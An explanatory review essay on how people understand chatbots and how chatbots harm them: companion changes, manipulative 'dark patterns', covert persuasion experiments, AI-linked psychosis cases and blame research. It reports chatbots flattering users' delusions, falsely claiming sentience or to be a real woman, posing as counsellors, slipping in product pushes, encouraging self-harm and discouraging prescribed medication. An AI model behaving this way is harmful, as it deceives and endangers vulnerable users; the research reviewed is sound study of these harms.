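In 2023, after the Italian data protection authority banned Replika, its maker removed erotic role-play from the app. The chatbots began to interrupt intimate conversations with corporate-sounding messages. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, users described their companions as "lobotomized", and moderators of a Reddit forum posted mental health resources.

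A sudden change like this gives researchers a natural experiment, because the company chooses the date for reasons unrelated to how any one user feels. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after both the Replika change and OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Users reacted badly to both changes, but Replika users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of loss. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. This is fairly strong evidence that the changes caused distress among people who post on Reddit, though other users may have minded less.

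For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. One described a model change as their companion "being ripped out of my arms". Another knew that they were emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and was still shocked when GPT-4o disappeared, so understanding the risk evidently doesn't always protect people from it.

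Some participants also said their companions had introduced sexual or violent content that they hadn't asked for and, in one case, couldn't stop. Safety systems upset people too. When ChatGPT changed tone during a sensitive conversation, one participant felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling".

Participants mostly managed these risks themselves. They reminded themselves that they were talking to a model, withheld their real names and were careful about whom they told. One had received death threats after posting about a companion. Some who reported problems said developers had blamed them, for instance by suggesting they must have prompted the unwanted content. Another participant had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for more than a month.

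Eom and colleagues conclude that companies control whether a companion continues to exist and how it behaves, while users are left responsible for dealing with the consequences. Participants similarly believed that the company's design choices caused the harm and that its talk of safety was often insincere. One suspected that OpenAI had presented a cost-cutting measure as concern for its users. The researchers interviewed only users, so the study doesn't include the companies' accounts. They also recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, and people who had been badly hurt may well have left those communities.

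Most participants wanted some limits on chatbots, but not a ban. Several supported age limits in principle, though some objected to handing over identity documents or doubted that checks would stop teenagers. One accepted intervention when someone was suicidal, but not safeguards that would "neuter the personality of the AI". Companies may find it hard to satisfy both wishes, since the same change of tone may feel like a rejection to one user and prompt another to call for help.

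## When users treat the chatbot as a tool

People often call a chatbot "just a tool" to reassure themselves or to warn someone else. People don't feel rude when they double-check a calculator, and they don't get attached to a spreadsheet. We would therefore expect someone who sees a chatbot as a tool to check its answers more and become less attached to it.

Some evidence supports the claim about attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a cold chatbot saw it as more of a tool and were less sad to leave it, though its coldness may have caused both. The evidence on checking is weaker, since Chen and colleagues' video presenting LLMs as tools didn't make people rely any less on an LLM's answers.

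Seeing a chatbot as a tool encourages people to give it instructions. After reading a reply with product recommendations slipped into it, one participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* planned to tell the chatbot that they weren't interested in buying anything. Others would ask for just the facts, without promotion or flattery. But they could do this only after they had noticed something was wrong.

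### Influence that looks like help

People don't expect an instrument to push them towards anything, so they may not notice when a chatbot does. *The Siren Song of LLMs* examined this with 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each of them read eleven scenarios based on reported incidents, with two replies to the same message. One reply was neutral and the other contained a "dark pattern", which the paper defines as a manipulative or deceptive strategy, intended or not, that steers people towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt. Participants noticed some of these much more often than others:

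| What the chatbot did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| Engaged in sexual role play with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Recommended products that nobody had asked for | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padded out a simple answer | 19 |
| Praised the user extravagantly | 17 |
| Used a paywalled article without disclosing it | 15 |

The paper's totals are slightly inconsistent, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. The researchers also asked whether either reply in each pair felt manipulative. People who aren't looking for manipulation would probably notice less of it.

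Some participants missed the manipulation because they thought chatbots were normally agreeable and wordy. Others cared only about whether the chatbot had done the job. When the chatbot buried the fix for a coding bug in a long explanation, several said the reply was fine because it contained the fix. They were judging the chatbot as they would a tool, which works badly when a reply is both useful and manipulative. One participant treated a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" and saw no room for deception in it.

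In another scenario, the chatbot praised a user's courage in stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming until she read the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider. She then felt deceived by the first reply, but people outside a study rarely have a second reply to compare.

The paper suggests that people who deny that a chatbot has any mind may resist its influence better but miss subtler cues. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. How well participants said they understood AI had no clear link with how much manipulation they noticed. Even when they recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases, sometimes because they enjoyed the praise.

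Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied academic references that were probably invented, 13 named the model and 11 the company. In the flattery scenario, six named the user. One thought the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area". Participants who found a reply deceptive often suspected that the company had designed it that way, while those who found it normal more often named the model or the user. Missing the manipulation may therefore also make people less likely to blame the company, much as observers who see a chatbot as a tool tend to blame its user more.

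### What a warning has to mention

Seeing a chatbot as a tool is a belief about what it is, but an experiment suggests that knowing what someone has set it up to do protects people better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and told all of them that the conversation came from a campaign promoting that policy. One group saw no further notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

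Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 when people could read the instructions. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Someone who thinks "this is only a machine" is in much the same position as the people who saw the label, unless they also ask who configured the machine and why.

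The experiment can't show which part of the instructions made the difference, and a simple warning may not be enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and telling participants that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably make it less persuasive. Perhaps people become more wary when they learn that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose, or warnings work better for some subjects than for others. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a modest intervention can help when the subject is politics.

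In *Just the Facts*, the AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Treating a chatbot as a tool may therefore not protect users from persuasion, because information is what most people want from a tool.

### How far a chatbot can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views on British policy issues by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more.

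The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

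*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but 37 claims are a lot to inspect in a conversation of about 15 minutes. Someone who wants only facts from a chatbot may get too many to check.

The AI could also affect how much people gave to charity. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, the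 researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

All of these people had agreed to take part in a conversation in which the other side was trying to persuade them. Most people who open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet haven't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

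- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also doubts that the laboratory results carry over, because there is no evidence of such persuasion in everyday use. But covert influence would be hard to see from outside, so the field experiment is a stronger reason for doubt than this lack of evidence.

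People who use a chatbot only for practical tasks may therefore have some protection, because they give it few openings to discuss politics. That doesn't help with the subjects they do bring up. When Ruth asks about her calf, that is the whole conversation, and a study of what a chatbot can slip into other conversations is weak evidence of how strongly it could influence her. The study also covered just one policy per person, and opinions about the economy may be harder to change than a guess about a sore leg.

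### Where users think their data goes

People who think of a chatbot as a tool may also forget that a company receives what they type. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 Americans used invented personal details to go through the steps of booking a hotel with two chatbots, then drew where they thought the information had gone. Google's Gemini (called Bard during most of the interviews) used Google's hotel service, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia.

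The drawings of Gemini varied. Four participants thought it collected their details and passed them to Google, four saw it as a window through which they dealt with Google, and four treated the two as the same thing. The other nine left Google out. All 21 left OpenAI out of their drawings of ChatGPT, which showed their details going to ChatGPT and then to Expedia. Twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had concerns about ChatGPT.

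People who forget the company behind a chatbot don't necessarily worry less. Eight of the nine people who left Google out of their drawings were still worried about Gemini. Google's reputation for collecting data and the familiar Expedia logo in ChatGPT probably mattered more. Some of the difference in worry between the two chatbots may also have been reasonable, because ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish the booking. Wang and colleagues didn't ask whether participants saw either chatbot as a tool, so the link to that belief is only an inference.

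Still, all 21 people left OpenAI out of their accounts of ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues consider all four kinds of drawing incomplete or inaccurate. Someone with such a picture may think carefully about whether to trust Expedia but never consider what information OpenAI keeps.

People seem to notice when a chatbot pries. Many participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* objected when a chatbot suddenly asked an intimate question. People may be less wary when a task seems to require the information, as a hotel booking requires a name. Seeing a chatbot as a tool could even lead them to disclose more, because someone who thinks better input produces a better answer has a good reason to type more. Ruth would have got better advice if she had mentioned the coach journey, and better still if she had added her medical history, but she would also have given the company a more detailed record of her health.

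### Calling it a tool and treating it as a partner

Believing that a chatbot is a tool can protect people only if they act on that belief. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops with 22 researchers who analyse interviews and similar material for a living. Each spent up to 45 minutes using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and suggest research questions. They also chose pictures that represented AI to them and discussed their experiences. Gulay and colleagues then compared what the participants said about AI with what they had typed to it.

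How participants described AI often differed from how they talked to the chatbot. One participant described AI as a car they were driving and worried about becoming obsolete without mastering "this tool", but told the chatbot "Excellent work!" Another compared writing prompts to learning to ride a bike, then asked the chatbot what would happen if they took a different theoretical approach, as they might ask a colleague. A third began by assigning the chatbot the role of a qualitative researcher. The chatbot praised the participant's corrections, and when the participant said they liked one of its ideas, it replied that it was glad.

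Gulay and colleagues call this gap relational dissonance. The person needn't feel any conflict, and usually doesn't notice it. The gap could help explain how someone who starts using a chatbot for practical tasks ends up using it for company.

However, the workshops may have encouraged the behaviour they were meant to study. The posters advertised a workshop on "Human-AI Relational Dynamics", and the instructions were to work "in partnership with your AI". People may also thank a chatbot just out of habit, or to get more of the same kind of answer.

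The paper goes further and argues that professionals can't use chatbots purely as instruments in this kind of work, but the evidence for that is weaker. Seven participants mostly gave orders, and none of them exchanged praise or thanks with the chatbot. This modestly supports the idea that people who treat a chatbot as a tool become less attached to it, though nobody could form much of an attachment in 45 minutes. Gulay and colleagues instead interpret the orders as an effort to maintain boundaries that a more predictable tool wouldn't require. But if thanking a chatbot and refusing to chat with it both count as signs of a relationship, it's hard to see what a user could have typed that would count against their claim.

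## Which users are hurt, and how far belief explains it

Most trials of chatbots have recruited adults from the general public, but many of the worst reported harms have happened to teenagers, people in a psychotic or manic episode, and older people whose judgement was failing. These people may have unusual beliefs about chatbots or use them more. The same conversation may also harm them more than it would harm others, regardless of what any of them believe.

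### How many people show signs of trouble

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving hallucinations or delusions, which are fixed beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, usually with very little sleep. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of these and other problems in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, so the percentages translate into large numbers of people:

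| What the conversations indicated | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They also count people who showed signs of trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been ill anyway, and some may have got useful help from it.

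When signs are this rare, a few false alarms can badly distort an estimate. Suppose 400 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detection system finds 360 of them but also wrongly flags 350 of the other 999,600. The company would report 710 in a million, or about 0.07%, when the true share was 0.04% and nearly half of the flagged users were well. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The system would also miss anyone who was ill but typed nothing that revealed it.

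### Children and adolescents

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and the UK to almost 40% in Brazil.

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 13% of American teenagers used AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used it for companionship.

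We know less about what young people think a chatbot is. In most countries in the Gallup survey, those with an AI companion tended to give the relationship a medium rating. Nearly half of the Australians with one rated it highly, but only 12% of the Poles did. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which most of the young people who had a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That fits the belief that a chatbot is a friend, but people can confide in something, such as a diary, without believing it is a friend.

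Gallup surveyed nobody under 15, and younger children may have quite different ideas about chatbots. A nine-year-old might think a chatbot is alive, or that it keeps secrets. To find out whether such beliefs matter, researchers would have to ask children what a chatbot knows, whether it can feel and who else sees their messages, then check whether the answers predict what the children tell it.

Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers couldn't determine whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier. Most had friends, since about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Young people without strong friendships of any kind were more likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. A teenager in that position may confide in a chatbot because they have no one else, whatever they believe it is.

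The most serious cases include the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and two deaths can't show how often chatbots contribute to it.

### People with or prone to psychosis or mania

Schizophrenia and related disorders often begin in the late teens or early twenties, which is also when people use AI the most. Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). They used a screening questionnaire to identify people at elevated risk of psychosis, though only a clinician could confirm the risk.

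People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but 22% of those who had tried one used it several times a day, compared with 10% of low-risk users. They also had about three times the odds of seeing AI as a therapist, and were more likely to see it as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Between 13% and 31% agreed with each of the survey's statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as paranoid thoughts about it.

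Believing a chatbot is a friend and using one heavily are both more common among people at risk. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. The risk may have, since someone having frightening experiences has good reason to look for a therapist, and a chatbot is free and available at any hour.

### How a delusion can grow in conversation

Clinicians describe users drifting into delusions over days or weeks, rather than at one tipping point, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The process might go like this:

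1. Someone who is isolated, unwell or short of sleep tells the chatbot about an idea that already feels important.
2. The chatbot puts the idea into better words, praises it and often makes it grander.
3. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a source that has read everything. Because the chatbot also seems to know and care about them, its agreement feels like loyalty.
4. The user types the grander version back, and the next reply builds on it.
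5. Relatives or doctors object. The chatbot helps the user explain the objections away, and the user talks to it more and to other people less.

Believing that a chatbot is an oracle and believing that it is a friend may be more dangerous together than separately. A user who saw it only as an oracle would still weigh its advice against that of a doctor who disagreed, and few people would accept a new theory of physics because an affectionate friend liked it. A user who thinks the chatbot both knows the answer and cares about them has less reason to check with anyone else. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the two beliefs separately.

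*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is a case report on a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken several drugs at a recreational event and then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

He had used AI reliably at home and at work for years, and wrote afterwards that he had begun to see it as a source he could trust. As the conversation went on, he grew attached to ChatGPT and ignored his family, friends and doctors. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it replied that he "might actually be at the frontier of human consciousness right now". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

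In the transcript, ChatGPT flattered him but also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, and consider any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He recovered after his care team restricted his use of ChatGPT, but he had also received medication and therapy and stopped taking psychedelics, so it is unclear how much the restriction helped.

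### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had reported it. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, had an LLM label every message, and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. One user first used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

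When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, but people who already intend to talk for a long time may also be more inclined to romance.

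A user could still see the chatbot as a friend after discovering that it had been wrong. One participant told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and might have lied, but stayed because they believed a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight.

Chatbots also responded inconsistently to people in danger. In response to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

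These logs are the most direct evidence of what happens in such conversations, but they can't show that believing a chatbot is sentient leads to delusions, because the researchers excluded logs without delusions, counted that belief as a sign of delusion, and had no comparison group. Plenty of people who are fond of a chatbot, and even some who think it can feel, may never become ill. The percentages are also approximate, since the LLM's labels matched the human ones 77.9% of the time in the sample.

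Newer models seem safer than older ones but are still not safe. OpenAI says a 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about severe mental health symptoms by 65%, judged by its own standards. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals.

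### What psychiatric records show

Researchers can also search hospital records, which include patients who never contacted a journalist or a support group. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers judged each case. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, or about 1 in 1,400 of the patients whose notes were searched. Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38, and other problems included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

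In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these cases the tip of the iceberg, because staff don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The search probably did miss cases. But clinicians may be more likely to mention a chatbot when they suspect it did harm, so 38 out of 126 would be a poor estimate of how often chatbots harm the patients who use them. Some of the notes described constructive uses, such as making sense of symptoms or easing loneliness.

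Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. They found 73 who had a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis | 28 | 17 |
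| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 |

The 28 patients in the first group were 0.013% of all patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The Danish rate is higher partly because it covers several kinds of harm. Worsened delusions alone affected about 1 in 4,900 of the Danish patients. Bergson and colleagues think their figure agrees with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things, since theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in one week.

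In 18 of the 28 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. In only three did it seem to have set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Most of the 28 patients had received psychiatric treatment before. This suggests that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one, although the researchers had to judge the chatbot's role from doctors' notes rather than from the chats.

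The high share of first episodes may mean that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. But doctors may also ask newly ill patients more about recent habits, while they may already have an explanation for someone who has been ill for twenty years. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was notably sycophantic, which may explain the timing, but by then many more people were using chatbots and doctors had heard more about the risks.

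### Isolated or cognitively impaired older adults

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. It repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet it, fell on the way to catch a train, and died three days later.

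Belief clearly mattered here, because he almost certainly wouldn't have packed a bag for the visit if he had known he was talking to a computer program. His belief went further than the friend belief, since people who love a Replika usually know that it is software. The chat carried a small "AI" label, which evidently didn't convince him. But the stroke may have contributed to the belief by making him easier to deceive, and separately to the injury by making him more likely to fall.

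One case can't show how common such beliefs are among older people. The older participants in the metaphor study trusted AI more, but that group started at about age 38, so it included many people of working age. Cognitive impairment could also matter in ways that a survey of beliefs wouldn't detect. For example, someone might understand that they are talking to a program and forget it a few days later.

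*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used 18 reported cases of harm to create 2,160 scenarios with invented users of different ages, sexes and incomes. The four LLMs tested tended to respond worse to elderly users. But GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, and a smaller version of it judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. The result may depend partly on how GPT-5 portrays old people, and the study did not measure how real older people would react to the replies.

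Users who are isolated but not impaired face a different problem. Ruth knows that she is talking to a chatbot, but she has few other people to talk to.

### People with little knowledge of AI

It seems obvious that people who know little about AI would be at greater risk. *The Parallel Consultation* recounts Østergaard's 2023 suggestion that chatbots could worsen delusions, partly because they seem so realistic and partly because they are so complicated that people's limited understanding of them leaves room for paranoia. This fits the fear that some novices felt when ChatGPT produced nonsense.

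There is good evidence that novices have mistaken beliefs about chatbots, but hardly any that they are harmed more than other users. They may use chatbots less, which would limit their exposure. Neither *The Siren Song of LLMs* nor Puppart and Aru's experiment with students found clear evidence that understanding AI protects people. Shah and Morrin's patient had years of experience with AI, and he trusted it partly because it had worked well for him.

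Knowing how a model works is also different from knowing when to doubt it. An engineer who can explain next-token prediction may still believe a chatbot that calls their theory of physics a breakthrough, particularly after four nights without sleep. Bergson and colleagues don't report how much their patients knew about AI. If clinicians recorded this, they could at least see whether novices were over-represented among their patients.

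### Separating the illness from the chatbot

"AI psychosis", a phrase journalists often use, isn't an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Illness alone could explain much of the pattern. Mania makes people sleep less, talk more and see enormous significance in their own ideas, and a chatbot will keep talking with them while other people are asleep.

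A delusion about AI isn't proof that AI caused it. People with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A 1919 psychiatric account described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

Sometimes the illness clearly comes first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He entered treatment for a first psychotic episode, and his time online grew until he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused an illness he already had, but it could still have made the illness harder to treat.

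A similar question arises in a lawsuit that a California man with bipolar disorder filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can lead to delusions and suicidal crises without a chatbot, but this doesn't disprove his claim that ChatGPT made an existing condition worse. Settling that would require knowing how he would have fared with a chatbot that disagreed with him, or with no chatbot.

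A randomised trial can answer that question for a group of people, though not for one man. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became slightly less lonely, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. Because people were assigned at random, existing loneliness can't easily explain the difference.

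The trial also suggests that some harm doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of participants. During the break, participants asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. Someone who sees a chatbot as only a tool could therefore still have fewer conversations with other people because of it.

A similar trial could test whether limiting chatbot use reduces delusions, but it would have to recruit people at high risk. If a share *p*₁ of people would normally have a delusional episode during the trial, and limiting their use would lower this to *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

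7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. If limiting use halved a risk of 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. If it halved a risk of 1 in 5, they would need about 200, which a network of early-psychosis clinics could plausibly recruit.

To isolate the effect of belief, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's behavior and people's beliefs about it independently. Half of the participants would use their usual chatbot, and the other half would use a version that never claims feelings and gently questions strange ideas. Half of each group would also get lessons designed to change what they believe a chatbot is. The researchers would measure beliefs, sleep and symptoms every week, and clinicians who didn't know which group each person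 was in would assess who had become ill.

If the belief causes the harm, teaching that changes it should help even people who keep the usual chatbot. If the chatbot's agreement causes the harm whatever people believe, only a chatbot that agrees less should help. If the illness causes both the belief and the heavy use, neither the teaching nor the different chatbot should make much difference. No ethics committee should let researchers give vulnerable people a chatbot that is likely to feed their delusions, so the usual chatbot would have to be reasonably safe already. That would make any effect harder to detect.

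Researchers could learn something sooner from existing records. Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. If patients agreed to link their chat logs to their medical records, researchers could see whether patients started calling the chatbot a friend before or after they stopped sleeping.

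## How people divide blame between the AI, the company and the user

Relatives, journalists and the public rarely wait for that kind of evidence before deciding who was at fault. They can blame the AI, the company that built or offered it, or the user, and often blame more than one. Psychologists study these judgments by having people read a short invented story in which an AI contributes to harm, then asking how much blame each party deserves. The answers depend heavily on the story and on whether people have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

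### The Path Model of Blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, separate blame from anger and from the judgment that something is bad. People can be angry about the weather, but they blame only a person or a group, and others expect them to be able to say why. The paper's Path Model sets out the questions that lead to blame:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or group, cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
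3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent have a good reason? People blame an agent least when the reason justifies the act.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

People may go through these questions quickly and without noticing. The order matters because each answer determines which question comes next. Applied to Ruth's untreated blood clot, the model gives something like this:

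| Question | Chatbot | Company | Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause? | It gave the wrong answer | It built and released the chatbot | She left out the coach journey and didn't check |
| Intention? | None, unless it has a mind | None | None |
| Duty to prevent harm? | Only if a program can have duties | Yes, to its users | Some, to look after herself |
| Able to prevent it? | It could have asked about travel | It could have made the chatbot ask | She could have rung a pharmacist, but saw no reason to |

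Nobody meant to hurt Ruth, so the blame depends mostly on duty and capacity. Observers could disagree about the company or Ruth, but the chatbot is the hardest case because the model of blame applies only to agents. Someone who sees the chatbot as a tool will look for a person to blame instead, while someone who sees it as a friend or an oracle may think it had duties to Ruth. These predictions from the model need testing.

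The order of the questions is also open to dispute. Spellman argues in a published reply, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, that people may move through the questions in both directions and more than once. An observer who already dislikes AI companies might blame the company first, then see it as more of a cause.

### Does seeing a mind in the AI protect the company?

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center offered early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders apologised and blamed the mistake on "very complex algorithms". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, uses the incident to introduce the worry that AI could become a scapegoat, because people who credit an AI with a mind may blame it more and the humans behind it less.

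In Study 1, 180 people each read three stories about an AI doing something wrong, such as labelling photos of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and divided the responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. For each extra point they gave the AI on the seven-point mind scale, people on average assigned it 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

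One sentence in the paper contradicts this, stating that people who credited the AI with more experience held the company more responsible. That sentence is probably a copying mistake, because its figures are identical to those given earlier for the AI's share, and the paper's table shows a negative correlation (−0.23) between the experience people credited to the AI and the company's share.

Study 1 can't show that seeing a mind in the AI causes the shift, so Joo varied the description of the AI in two experiments. The 101 people in Study 3 read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some also read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. They gave the AI 10% of the responsibility and the company 23%. People who didn't read this description gave the AI 6% and the company 29%. But Joo tested for differences only in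 the predicted direction, and with ordinary tests both would have fallen just short of statistical significance.

In Study 2, 163 people rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7, so blaming one party more didn't require blaming another less. Describing the AI as human-like raised its rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, but that rise could be due to chance.

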